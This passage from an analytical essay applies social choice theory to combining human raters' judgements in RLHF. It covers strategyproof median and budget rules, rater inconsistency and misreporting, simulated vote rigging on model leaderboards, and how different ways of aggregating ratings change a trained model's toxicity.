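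Halpern and colleagues bound how much welfare can be lost in the worst case when each rater gives only one comparison. If raters' values lie between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ measures how consistently they pick the answer they value more, then no method can guarantee more than about $2/\eta$ of the best achievable welfare when $\eta$ is large. Bradley–Terry training, the standard method, can guarantee at most about $1/\eta$. With $\eta = 20$, these limits are roughly 10% and 5%. Asking each rater for two comparisons can recover much of the missing information, under conditions on how preferences vary.

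Ratings record how strongly each rater prefers an answer, but adding them up makes sense only if a point means the same for every rater. In the original medical example, raters 1 and 2 prefer the careful answer by 1 and 4 points, and rater 3 prefers the full answer by 4, so the careful answer wins by 1 point. If each of rater 3's points stood for more than 1.25 of the other raters' points, the full answer would serve the group better, but we can't tell from the twelve ratings whether they do.

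The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a society's preferences over uncertain prospects obey the usual axioms of rational choice, and the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then it must rank those prospects by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues use this theorem to justify maximising a weighted sum. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so rater 3 could still have a weight of 1 or 1.3.

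Amartya Sen asked in 1970 which changes to people's numbers should leave the collective choice unaffected. A sum passes his test for what he called cardinal unit comparability, which allows the change

$$u_i \;\to\; \alpha u_i + b_i, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

Here $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility, $b_i$ can differ from person to person, and $\alpha$ must be the same for everyone. Rater 1 could add 10 to every answer's total and the careful answer would still win by 1. If rater 3 alone doubled every mark, the full answer would win by 3.

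Comparable ratings get around Arrow's theorem, which covers only rules that use rankings alone. Averaging them meets all of Arrow's conditions, since it respects unanimity, orders any two answers by the ratings of those two alone, and makes nobody a dictator. But Sen also showed that ratings that capture strength of preference aren't enough if they can't be compared across people. If each person's scale can stretch separately, Arrow's conclusion returns. Comparable ratings don't get around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because a rater can exaggerate on a shared scale as easily as on a private one.

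*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) lists six levels of comparability, from rankings that share nothing between people up to numbers with a common unit and a true zero. Rules for combining raters need different levels:

| Rule across raters | What the numbers have to mean |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, Borda count | Each rater's own order of the answers |
| Sum or average | A point is worth the same to every rater, though their zeros can differ |
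| Median, or following the worst-off rater | A given score means the same level of satisfaction from every rater |
| Product | Each rater's zero is real, though the size of a point can differ |

*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) explains that scores on a shared scale from 0 to 10 aren't comparable between raters, because people's utilities differ in magnitude. A common remedy is to standardise each rater's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, but this isn't guaranteed to work. In the medical example, each rater has only two totals, so standardising would turn the higher into +1 and the lower into −1. Rater 3's four-point preference would then count the same as rater 1's one-point preference, and the careful answer would win by two votes to one.

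Fixing the ends of the scale is more promising. The same paper suggests that showing raters a correct and an incorrect translation might give them shared endpoints. HelpSteer2's guidelines do something similar by defining a 4 for correctness as an answer with nothing false or missing. This would be harder for harmlessness, since raters may agree on which answer is most dangerous but disagree about how bad it is.

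*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes asking raters how much they would pay to get one answer instead of another, since a 1 out of 5 isn't meaningfully five times worse than a 5. Money has a real unit, but treating a \$5 difference as worth five \$1 differences assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a person. Adding the amounts up as welfare also requires assuming that a dollar is worth the same to everybody, but a rich rater can offer more than a poor one for the same convenience.

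*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) derives Sen's condition from a definition of when people's utilities share a common unit. This gives the sum an ethical meaning where the definition holds. It doesn't hold for every group, so a developer would have to establish that it holds for the raters in question.

### Who the voters are

An election has a fixed set of voters, and the result binds them. Conitzer and colleagues distinguish the stakeholders, everyone the AI system affects, from the smaller group who give feedback. They note that developers have mostly recruited this group through platforms such as Mechanical Turk and companies such as Scale AI, and suggest selecting it with methods used for citizens' assemblies or letting stakeholders elect representatives.

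The theorems about lying apply to whoever submits the reports, provided they have preferences over the outcome. But social welfare here is an average over the raters, so if they don't represent the people the model will serve, a strategyproof method can maximise the raters' welfare without doing the same for those people.

The set of voters may not be fixed either. Conitzer and colleagues raise the requirement of false-name-proofness, which means that nobody gains by taking part through several accounts. This matters online, though hardly at all when colleagues vote by raising their hands. The median is strategyproof for any fixed list of voters, but a rater can still move it by adding accounts. In the medical example, the full answer's harmlessness scores of 3, 5 and 9 have a median of 5. If the rater who gave it 9 opens two more accounts, the reports become 3, 5, 9, 9 and 9, and the median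 rises to 9.

Voters also usually have equal say. In a pooled fit, a rater's influence grows with the number of comparisons they judge, so someone who judges 5,000 pairs counts fifty times as much as someone who judges 100. Conitzer and colleagues allow that unequal weights may sometimes be right for AI, for example if some raters have more experience. This depends on the raters' role, since unequal weights would be odd in an election but sensible in a panel of experts.

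### Three jobs a rater might have

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely decide what their raters are for. He distinguishes three roles. In the extension role, raters apply the designers' own judgements to cases the designers have no time to look at. In the evidence role, they help the designers learn a fact or what a community thinks. In the authority role, they have some right to decide how the model should behave, because they represent the people it affects.

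OpenAI's InstructGPT project is his clearest case of extension. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's 2022 project looks more like evidence gathering, since its researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement. For authority, he cites jury learning, a 2022 method in which a developer chooses which groups should decide a question and in what proportions.

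A rating is a preference over outcomes, with a claim to be counted, only when the rater is in the authority role. Designers can overrule a rater in the extension role when they disagree, because the rater was trying to reproduce the designers' view. A rater in the evidence role gives the designers a reason to believe something, which better evidence can outweigh. A rater in the authority role gives them a reason to act even if they disagree, much as a legislature does.

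Coyne thinks raters can acquire this authority if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by them. Contractors whom a company hires, trains on worked examples and drops for disagreeing meet neither condition. HelpSteer2 keeps the three ratings that agree best, which makes sense if the raters are measuring a fact but would amount to discarding the minority's ballots if they were voting.

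Helpfulness and harmlessness each contain questions for different roles:

| Role | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does the answer have the tone the company wants? | Does it break the company's content policy? |
| Evidence | Is the stated dose correct? Did the user get what they needed? | Would the stated dose kill someone? Would most people find the joke offensive? |
| Authority | Should the model give its view on a disputed political question or decline to? | How much risk of misuse is acceptable in return for a fuller answer? |

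Most of helpfulness belongs in the first two rows. Coyne thinks style is for the designers to decide, because the model is their product and outsiders have little standing. Whether an answer met a user's need is a question about that user, and other raters can only offer evidence about it. Dai and Fleisig similarly distinguish preferences, which a developer can satisfy separately for each user, from judgements that must apply to everybody. If one user likes long answers and another likes short ones, the model can give each of them what they like without a vote.

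Harmlessness is harder to divide up, because an answer can hurt people other than the user who asked for it. Whether a dose is lethal is a question of fact, so a toxicologist's rating should count for more than a layperson's. The offensiveness of a joke depends on what a community thinks, so the developer needs a representative sample and should keep the spread of opinion instead of reducing it to a majority label. But no expert can determine how much risk strangers should bear so that a patient gets a complete answer. Reasonable people persistently disagree about that, and Coyne holds that treating ratings as evidence is a mistake in such cases. The designers can decide it themselves or give raters authority over it.

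Choosing the attribute weights means answering the same kind of question, since they determine how much helpfulness can make up for a given amount of harm. Coyne recommends a separate process for each quality, with its own raters, instructions and way of combining judgements. He concedes that this doesn't settle conflicts between the qualities, and suggests asking which of the three roles should decide them. If that role is authority, the weights are the part of the reward model that most resembles the result of an election, and the developer should collect opinions on them as votes. A single overall mark out of 7 can't serve as such a vote, because it mixes a rater's knowledge of medicine with their reading of company policy and their own tolerance for risk.

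The role also determines what counts as a misreport. A rater in the extension role who honestly records their own opinion has misreported if the company's policy differs. For factual questions, hidden test questions and accuracy bonuses are suitable remedies. Neither works for a vote, which has no correct answer to check against, so strategyproof rules and charges matter most there. All of this assumes that raters have an opinion to report, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish that before combining any ratings.

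Instructions often leave the rater's role unclear. Coyne points out that InstructGPT's raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which they could have judged by company policy, community standards or their own views, and raters may well have understood it differently. Raters also still have their own motives after they are assigned a role. A contractor who is told to apply the company's policy on medicines but thinks it too strict can still rate the full answer higher than the policy warrants.

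## Does rating attributes separately make lying easier or harder?

A contractor who wants the full answer to win has one number to falsify if the company asks for an overall rating, and several if it asks for a rating on each attribute. Separate ratings also give the company more numbers to check. Whether they help the contractor or the company depends on what the contractor wants and how the developer combines them.

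In the medical example, the lie that worked under averaging fails when we take the median on each attribute. If Rater 3 marks the careful answer's helpfulness 4 instead of 6, the median of 6, 7 and 4 is still 6. But Rater 3 can still make the full answer win by marking the careful answer's harmlessness 7 instead of 9.

This second lie helps rater 3 only if they care which answer wins. If they just wanted an accurate harmlessness score, the lie would move the score two points away from their own view.

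### Honest grades and honest rankings

In *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, Balinski and Laraki (2007) separately defined two kinds of strategyproofness for juries that grade wines, skaters or candidates on a shared scale. A rule is strategyproof in grading if a judge who wants a competitor's final grade to be close to the judge's own honest grade can't gain by misreporting. It is strategyproof in ranking if a judge who prefers A to B can't raise A's final grade or lower B's by misreporting when the rule puts B ahead.

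The only grading rules that are strategyproof in grading are those that sort the grades and pick the one in a fixed position, such as the median or the second highest. No grading rule is strategyproof in ranking.

The median partly protects rankings. Suppose B has a higher median than A, and a judge wants to reverse that result. The judge may be able to lower B's median or raise A's, but not both. They can lower B's median only if their honest grade for B is at or above it, and raise A's only if their honest grade for A is at or below it. A judge who met both conditions would have graded B above A, and so wouldn't want A to win.

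With overall marks, this partial protection helps the developer in the medical example. The raters' totals are 12, 13 and 19 for the full answer and 13, 17 and 15 for the careful one, so the medians are 13 and 15. Rater 3 can't raise the full answer's median and can lower the careful answer's only to 13, which makes a tie. With separate ratings, the same rater could make the full answer win outright.

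Separate ratings can also remove the half-protection altogether. Here are three different raters with invented marks:

| | Full answer (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Careful answer (helpfulness, harmlessness) |
|---|---|---|
| Rater X | (10, 4) | (7, 5) |
| Rater Y | (6, 5) | (5, 10) |
| Rater Z | (6, 9) | (9, 9) |
| Median | (6, 5) | (7, 9) |

When rater X rates honestly, the careful answer wins by 16 to 11, though X prefers the full answer by 14 to 12. If X marks the full answer's harmlessness 10, its median harmlessness rises to 9. If X also marks the careful answer's helpfulness 0, its median helpfulness falls to 5, and the full answer wins by 15 to 14. X needed both lies, and both moved a median because X's honest marks were on different sides of the median on different attributes. If each rater had given one overall mark, X could only have forced a tie.

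Balinski and Laraki also add the number of judges who can raise a final grade to the number who can lower it. For a panel of three, this total is at most 6 for an average and 4 for a median. When the developer adds the medians of two attributes, the total for the full answer in the original example is 5, and with other marks it can reach 6, the same as for an average. Each rater still has less power than under an average, because a lie can move a median only as far as the next rater's mark.

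When answers are compared by their median grades, raters who are polarised over two answers gain nothing by lying to change which one wins. Balinski and Laraki (2017), in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, call voters polarised over two candidates if the higher a voter grades one, the lower that voter grades the other, and note that this is when voters are most tempted to manipulate. Suppose three raters give the full answer 3, 5 and 9 overall and the careful answer 9, 7 and 4. The careful answer wins by a median of 7 to 5. The rater who gave 9 and 4 wants the full answer to win, but those grades are already above the first median and below the second, so exaggerating them changes neither. Rating attributes separately weakens this protection, because raters who are divided over an answer's risks may agree about how helpful it is, and a rater close to the median on helpfulness can move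 it.

### Medians of weights when attributes conflict

The approximately strategyproof algorithm of Kleine Buening and colleagues takes medians of the raters' weights, not of their ratings. Its guarantee assumes that the policy can reach every combination of attribute levels, because then raising one attribute never requires lowering another, and a separate majority vote settles each one. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) proves more generally that when the dimensions of a decision are separable, a rule that is strategyproof on each one is strategyproof overall.

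The argument breaks down when more of one attribute means less of the other. Suppose the model can give only the two answers from the earlier two-rater example, $a$ with features (1/2, 1/2) and $b$ with features (3/4, 0). Three raters have these weights on helpfulness and harmlessness:

| | Weights | Value of $a$ | Value of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | (4, 1.5) | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| Rater 2 | (1, 3) | 2.00 | 0.75 |
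| Rater 3 | (1, 0.4) | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| **Total** | | **5.45** | **4.50** |
| Median weights, all honest | (1, 1.5) | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Median weights, rater 1 reports (4, 0) | (1, 0.4) | 0.70 | 0.75 |

With honest reports, the median weights favor $a$. If rater 1 claims not to care about harmlessness, the median weight on it falls from 1.5 to 0.4 and the policy gives $b$. Rater 1 gains 0.25, but the raters' total welfare falls by 17%, from 5.45 to 4.5.

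Rater 1 doesn't have to report 0, because any harmlessness weight below 0.5 has the same effect. If the developer averaged the weights instead of taking the median, rater 1 would have to claim a harmlessness weight below −0.4, or nearly double the weight on helpfulness. So although developers would adopt the median to discourage lying, it lets a smaller and more believable lie succeed here.

Suppose we add an answer $c$ with features (3/4, 1/2). It is as helpful as $b$ and as harmless as $a$, so every rater likes it best and rater 1's lie no longer matters. Such an answer must exist if every combination of attributes is possible. That assumption is fairly plausible for attributes such as length and correctness, since a correct answer can usually be made longer or shorter. For the medical question, it would require an answer that gives the patient every detail but nothing useful to someone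 planning harm. A developer who had that answer would not need raters to vote on how to trade off the two attributes.

Economists have studied this restriction in voting. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998), in *Strategy-Proof Voting on Compact Ranges*, showed that when some combinations are unavailable, median-style rules remain strategyproof only if they meet an extra requirement, the intersection property. Barberà, Massó and Neme (2000), in *Voting by Committees Under Constraints*, found something similar for groups that choose a set of items. The votes on different items must then depend on each other in ways determined by which sets are possible. A developer therefore can't simply take a separate median for each attribute.

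The raters' own preferences also have to be separable, meaning that what a rater wants on one attribute doesn't depend on the level of another. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, warns that this often fails for helpfulness and harmlessness, since a very helpful response may necessarily carry some risk. For example, a rater might want a response to include a medicine's maximum dose only if it also has a clear warning. That rater can't honestly say whether the dose should be included without knowing whether the warning will be there.

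Voting on whole answers avoids both problems. In the method of Wojtowicz and colleagues, raters vote on each question the model may face. The method works even when some combinations of attributes are impossible, because a choice on one question doesn't restrict the choices on the others. In the example above, raters 1 and 3 prefer $b$, so $b$ wins by two votes to one. Nobody gains by lying, but the vote ignores how strongly rater 2 prefers $a$. Honest voting therefore gives the same result as rater 1's lie did under the median, with the same total welfare of 4.5.

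### Approving each attribute but not the answer

The order in which a developer combines raters and attributes matters even with yes-or-no judgements. Suppose an answer is acceptable only if it is both helpful and harmless, and three raters judge it:

| | Helpful? | Harmless? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater P | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater Q | Yes | No | No |
| Rater R | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

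If the developer takes a majority vote on each attribute first, the answer passes on both and is acceptable. If each rater combines the attributes first, two of the three reject it. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because a panel of judges can reach a different verdict by voting on each element of a case than by voting on the outcome.

Whether raters should vote on each attribute or on the whole answer depends on what they are judging. If the attributes are matters of fact, such as whether the stated dose is right, voting on each one uses every rater's judgement of every fact. If raters are deciding what they are willing to accept, voting on each attribute can approve an answer that most of them would reject.

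The two orders also create different incentives. When raters vote on the answer as a whole, there are only two outcomes, so nobody can gain by voting against their own view. When they vote on each attribute, rater Q, who thinks the answer is helpful but harmful, can get it rejected by falsely calling it unhelpful. Q has no reason to lie about harmlessness, because Q already votes no on that attribute and is outvoted. A developer who investigates the disputed harmlessness votes will therefore find only honest ones.

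Raters who score each attribute separately have no reason to lie if they care about getting each judgement right, but they may have a reason to if they care about whether the answer passes. The same is true of Balinski and Laraki's judges.

### Asking raters for the weights

A developer could also ask raters directly how much each attribute should count, for example by having them divide 100% between helpfulness and harmlessness. With two attributes, the harmlessness share determines the helpfulness share, so each rater reports only one number and the developer can take the median.

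Taking the median of the harmlessness shares that raters report gives them no reason to lie, even when the attributes conflict, provided that the policy always gives the highest-scoring answer and each rater values answers by a weighted sum of the attributes. As the harmlessness share of the total weight rises, the policy moves step by step from the most helpful answers towards the most harmless ones. A rater's satisfaction never falls until the share reaches the one they prefer, and never rises after that. Moulin showed that the median is strategyproof for such single-peaked preferences.

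In the example with $a$ and $b$, the raters' harmlessness shares are 27%, 75% and 29%, and the policy gives $b$ whenever the share is below a third. The median is 29%, so $b$ wins when the raters report honestly. Asking for shares means rater 1 can no longer gain by lying, but it also discards the information that rater 2 cares a great deal, and total welfare is again 4.5.

With three or more attributes, the separate medians may not add up to 100%. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, studied this problem for residents dividing a city's money between projects. One of their examples has three voters and three projects, which could equally be style, helpfulness and harmlessness:

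| | Style | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Rater 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Rater 3 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 10% | 110% |
| Their rule | 40% | 40% | 20% | 100% |

Dividing the medians by 1.1 would make them sum to 100% again, but a rater could then gain from a small lie. Rater 3 wants harmlessness to get 10%, but it would get 9.1%. By claiming 11.1% for harmlessness and 88.9% for style, rater 3 would bring harmlessness to exactly 10%, and the total distance from their ideal on the other two attributes would not increase.

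Freeman and colleagues propose a rule that adds extra ballots, as Moulin's does, but lets them move. With three raters there are four extra ballots, which start at 0 and spread upward, evenly spaced, until the medians add up to 100%. Here they stop at 0%, 20%, 40% and 60%. The median of these four numbers and the three raters' style shares is 40%, and the same calculation gives 40% for helpfulness and 20% for harmlessness.

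Freeman and colleagues prove that moving the extra ballots doesn't give raters a way to gain by lying. Suppose a rater lies while the extra ballots stay still. Each median can then move only away from the rater's ideal, by amounts $y_1, y_2, \dots$, so the rater loses $\sum_j |y_j|$. The ballots then move to restore the sum of the medians, which shifts the medians by $\left|\sum_j y_j\right|$ in total. Even if all of this shift helps the rater, the gain can't exceed the loss.

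The proof assumes that raters add up the gaps between each final share and their own, and that a gap of one percentage point is equally bad on every attribute and in either direction. If rater 1 cares much more about harmlessness than about the other two attributes, lying can benefit them. Claiming 100% for harmlessness changes the result to 50%, 25% and 25%. This moves the style and helpfulness shares further from rater 1's own, but raises harmlessness from 20% to 25%. Rater 1 benefits if a one-point gap on harmlessness matters to them more than five times as much as a one-point gap on either of the others.

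People do seem to weigh such gaps unevenly. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets*, Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025) asked Israeli voters for their ideal public budget, then had them choose between pairs of other budgets. They analysed 1,778 responses that passed attention checks. Fewer than 10% of participants consistently treated increases and decreases alike and gave every item the same importance. Almost 90% answered as if their preferences were single-peaked, which is all that the two-attribute median needs. The budgets covered ministries and city departments, so raters might think differently about attributes of a chatbot's answers. Still, these results are a reason to trust a median of shares with two attributes more than any of these rules with five.

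Developers also have to choose between truthful rules. If 100 raters want all the weight on helpfulness and 99 want it all on harmlessness, the rule that minimises the total gap gives harmlessness no weight, while the rule with evenly spaced ballots gives it 99/199, or just under half. The second result seems much better for a safety attribute, but the evenly spaced rule sometimes produces weights that could be changed to please some raters more without displeasing anyone.

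Freeman and colleagues proved that every proportional rule in their family has this fault. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) studies truthful rules outside that family, but *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) cites a later proof that no truthful rule can avoid both faults under the same measure of distance. Another attractive idea is to give each rater control of an equal part of the total weight and never put that part on an attribute that already has more than the rater thinks it should. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (2026) shows that if such a rule treats all attributes alike, some raters can gain by misreporting.

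### More detail to check, more places to lie

Separate ratings help a developer most on attributes with checkable answers. For example, a developer who has looked up the correct dose of a drug can use it as a hidden test of the raters' correctness scores. An overall score of 3 out of 10 can't be checked this way, because the rater might have disliked the tone.

On contested attributes, the extra detail from separate ratings is less useful for catching lies than it looks. After rater 3 lies in the medical example, the careful answer's harmlessness marks are 7, 10 and 7. Rater 3 now agrees exactly with rater 1, so a filter that drops raters who disagree with the rest would drop rater 2, who is honest. This happens because a liar never has to go beyond another rater's mark to move the median. Under averaging, rater 3's false helpfulness mark of 4 stood out a little against the honest 6 and 7.

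Raters may also not judge each attribute separately. Wine judges traditionally score 14 attributes and add up the points, but Balinski and Laraki report strong evidence that judges decide on the total first and then fill in points to match. In a 2006 competition near Bordeaux with 60 judges and 1,247 wines, the judges preferred to give a single verdict from "excellent" to "mediocre". If raters of chatbot answers also start from an overall judgement, their attribute scores only restate it. The high correlation between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 is consistent with that. Raters who do this might not think of their scores as lies.

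Keeping the attribute weights secret offers little protection against misreporting. A rater who wants an answer to lose can give it low marks on everything, which can't help the answer if every weight is positive. The exception is an attribute with a negative weight, such as verbosity, which was weighted −0.4 in Nvidia's published formula. Giving an answer a low verbosity score would have raised its total.

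## Do raters misreport, and how much does it matter?

In theory, rater 3 can make the full answer win by misreporting a single score, but the theorems don't show whether real raters do this. For misreporting to matter, raters have to report something other than what they think, they have to do it to steer the model, and the trained model has to change as a result. There is some evidence for each, but nobody seems to have tested all three on the same raters.

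### Ratings with no settled opinion behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often raters contradict themselves in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people scored answers or prompts on a 100-point scale. They compared the scores each person gave to near-identical items and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The 20% understates how often a typical PRISM rater was inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, so the steadier raters must have supplied most of the pairs.

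In 44 of the PRISM cases, a rater had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. In one of those 14, a rater scored a neutral reply to the question of whether Kanye is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one reading and evasive on the other. The sample is small and the sorting relies on the researchers' judgement, but the lack of a real opinion seems the most likely reason for scoring the same reply to "Hello" both 10 and 100.

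The instability affects safety labels. In PluriHarms, raters scored how harmful prompts were. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the other half. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the shift in mean ratings that filtering causes, but if both halves gave equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

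None of this looks like strategic misreporting. A rater who wanted a more permissive model would have no reason to rate a greeting 10 one day and 100 another, or to score two wordings of the same dangerous request differently. One PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that raters' demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. If a political faction had been trying to move the labels, ideology should have explained more of it.

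The unsteady raters leaned towards "harmless", as a permissive faction would, but random scoring could produce the same lean. A rater who picks scores at random averages 50, which would look permissive if most of the prompts were clearly harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inattention can't be the only cause, because inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

The method can't rule out strategic misreporting, though, because it would count a rater who always lies in the same direction as steady.

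These findings also make it harder to say what counts as a misreport. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which raters failed to notice when someone had swapped their stated preferences. A rater who misses the swap hasn't lied, but a developer can't treat their choice as a firm opinion either.

### Raters who know they are misreporting

Some raters knowingly misreport. The contractor who told Cox about picking the worst answer on purpose is one, but we can't tell from a single anecdote how common this is. According to *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, a substantial number of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, lie about their demographics, experience or devices in screening questions to get access to better-paid work.

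Others misreport to save effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking AI-suggested labels showed a weak tendency to report too few errors, which reduced their workload. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. This suggests that bonuses may not make ratings more accurate, though the task was correcting labels, not judging chatbot answers.

In all these cases the raters wanted money or less work, and nothing suggests they cared how the model would later behave. An and Du write that annotators act strategically once they understand the aggregation rule, but they support this with a proof that Borda-style fitting rewards false reports, not with observations of annotators.

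### Exaggeration in the laboratory

Economists have tested whether people exaggerate when they have a stake in an outcome decided by averaging their answers. The participants were students choosing budgets or numbers, so the results are better evidence about aggregation rules than about how raters behave.

In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) put 120 students in groups of five to divide 100 units of money between three projects. Each student had an assigned ideal division and earned more the closer the group's result came to it. Half the groups used the average of the five proposals, and the others used the median for each project, rescaled so the three medians added up to 100.

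Only about 6% of proposals under the average matched the student's true ideal, compared with 19% under the median. The students quickly learned to misreport under the average. Among those who knew nothing about the others' ideals, the share of honest proposals fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth.

Four in five proposals under the median were still false, so it did not make people honest. But most of these lies were harmless. About 60% of all proposals under the median were as good for the student as any other, assuming everybody else was honest, so many students misreported in ways that could not have helped or hurt them. In two set-ups, one student could have secured their exact ideal with a clever false report, but nobody found it. Some students wrote afterwards that they had tried to irritate the others. Students earned more under the median, about 39 points per round against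 33.

*Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) tested dropping extreme votes, which resembles how many developers handle outliers. In groups of five, 135 students each chose a number from 1 to 100 and earned more the closer the group's result came to their own target. The result was either the plain average, the average after dropping the highest and lowest votes, or the median. Most votes were at the ends of the scale under both kinds of average, and far fewer were under the median.

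An example from the paper, rescaled to 0–100, shows why trimming fails to discourage exaggeration. Five voters have targets of 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85. When everyone votes strategically under either average, the three with the lowest targets vote 0 and the other two vote 100.

| Rule | Result if all are honest | Result if all vote strategically |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 39 | 40 |
| Average without the highest and lowest votes | 35 | 33 |
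| Median | 25 | 25 |

Trimming removes one 0 and one 100 but leaves in the other exaggerated votes. In the experiment, the group's choice ended up 8.5 points from the honest result under the plain average, 9.4 under the trimmed average and 2.3 under the median. Nvidia's filter for HelpSteer2 used a slightly different rule, keeping the three ratings out of five that agreed best. Still, the experiment's result is a reason to doubt that discarding outliers would discourage raters with a stake in the outcome from exaggerating.

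When all the voters exaggerate, their exaggerations can largely cancel, and in the table the average moves by only one point. The distortion is larger when only one side exaggerates. If the two voters with high targets vote 100 and the other three stay honest, the average rises from 39 to 49.

### How much people need to know

Those students knew the rule, saw the result after each round and could work out which way to skew their reports. Raters usually have much less information, and an older experiment suggests this matters a lot.

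Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, had 144 students vote in committees of three on four options. The committees used the Borda count, a voting rule that ordinary reward-model fitting resembles. One member of each committee knew the other two members' preferences and could get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Only 11% of these members did so in one version of the experiment and 17% in another. The share rose to about half when they also saw how the others had voted.

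Many of the informed members who hadn't seen the votes misreported in the opposite direction. In 47% of cases they gave extra support to their second choice, which was likely to win anyway, because they feared a worse outcome.

Among the members who knew only their own preferences, 75% ranked the options honestly. The other 25% misreported, even though they had no information that could have helped them benefit from lying. Their answers to a questionnaire suggest that some of them had made the effort to turn up and felt that reporting their true preferences amounted to doing nothing.

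A contractor who sees two answers on a screen is in much the same position as these uninformed voters. Kube and Puppe regard their 50% as an upper limit on manipulation in real settings, which are more complicated. That claim seems too strong where people vote repeatedly and see the results, given how fast honest voting collapsed in Karlsruhe.

### Leaderboards, where some voters do have a stake

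Public leaderboards rank language models by popular vote. On LMArena, the best known, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site fits Bradley–Terry scores to their choices. A high rank brings publicity and customers, so a company has a motive to interfere with the voting.

Two papers have estimated how many false votes it takes to change a model's rank on a leaderboard. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found in a simulation that fewer than 1,000 votes could move a leading model up or down by one place. Raising the lowest-ranked model it considered by four places took 381 votes, while raising the fifth-ranked model by the same amount took 3,127. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), 20,000 added votes raised a model by about ten places under the most effective strategies.

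*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated adding false votes to about 100,000 real ones. Adding up to 10,000 votes raised some models by as many as 20 places, and fewer than 2,000 were often enough to raise a model two or three places. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. LMArena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so by that proportion a rise of two or three places there could take up to about 100,000 false votes.

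These figures measure the opportunity to manipulate a ranking. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not try to move a live ranking, and simulations can't show whether any company has done so.

Rankings also make the underlying scores look more fragile than they are. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed which model came first by removing 2 of 57,477 votes. That can happen only when the top two models are almost tied. Fleisig and colleagues likewise found that the easiest models to move were those just below a cluster with slightly higher scores. A reward model outputs scores, not ranks, and a tiny change in a score matters little unless the developer optimises very hard against that score.

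Leaderboards may still be a fair guide to training data that comes from user feedback. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal for GPT-4o came from users, not from supervised, hired raters. Anyone with an account can give this feedback, just as anyone can vote on LMArena.

### Whose ratings, and how a developer combines them

There is much better evidence that a trained model changes when its ratings do. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person scored five answers to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Raters of the same answer disagreed 85% of the time.

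Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different parts of the data. They trained directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model, and used another language model to score the results. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness was about 5 points higher in models trained on liberals' ratings than in those trained on conservatives', and also about 5 points higher in models trained on White raters' ratings than in those trained on Black raters'.

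The way of combining disagreeing raters mattered more. These are the reductions in toxicity, compared with the untrained models:

| Way of combining the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one rater per answer | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

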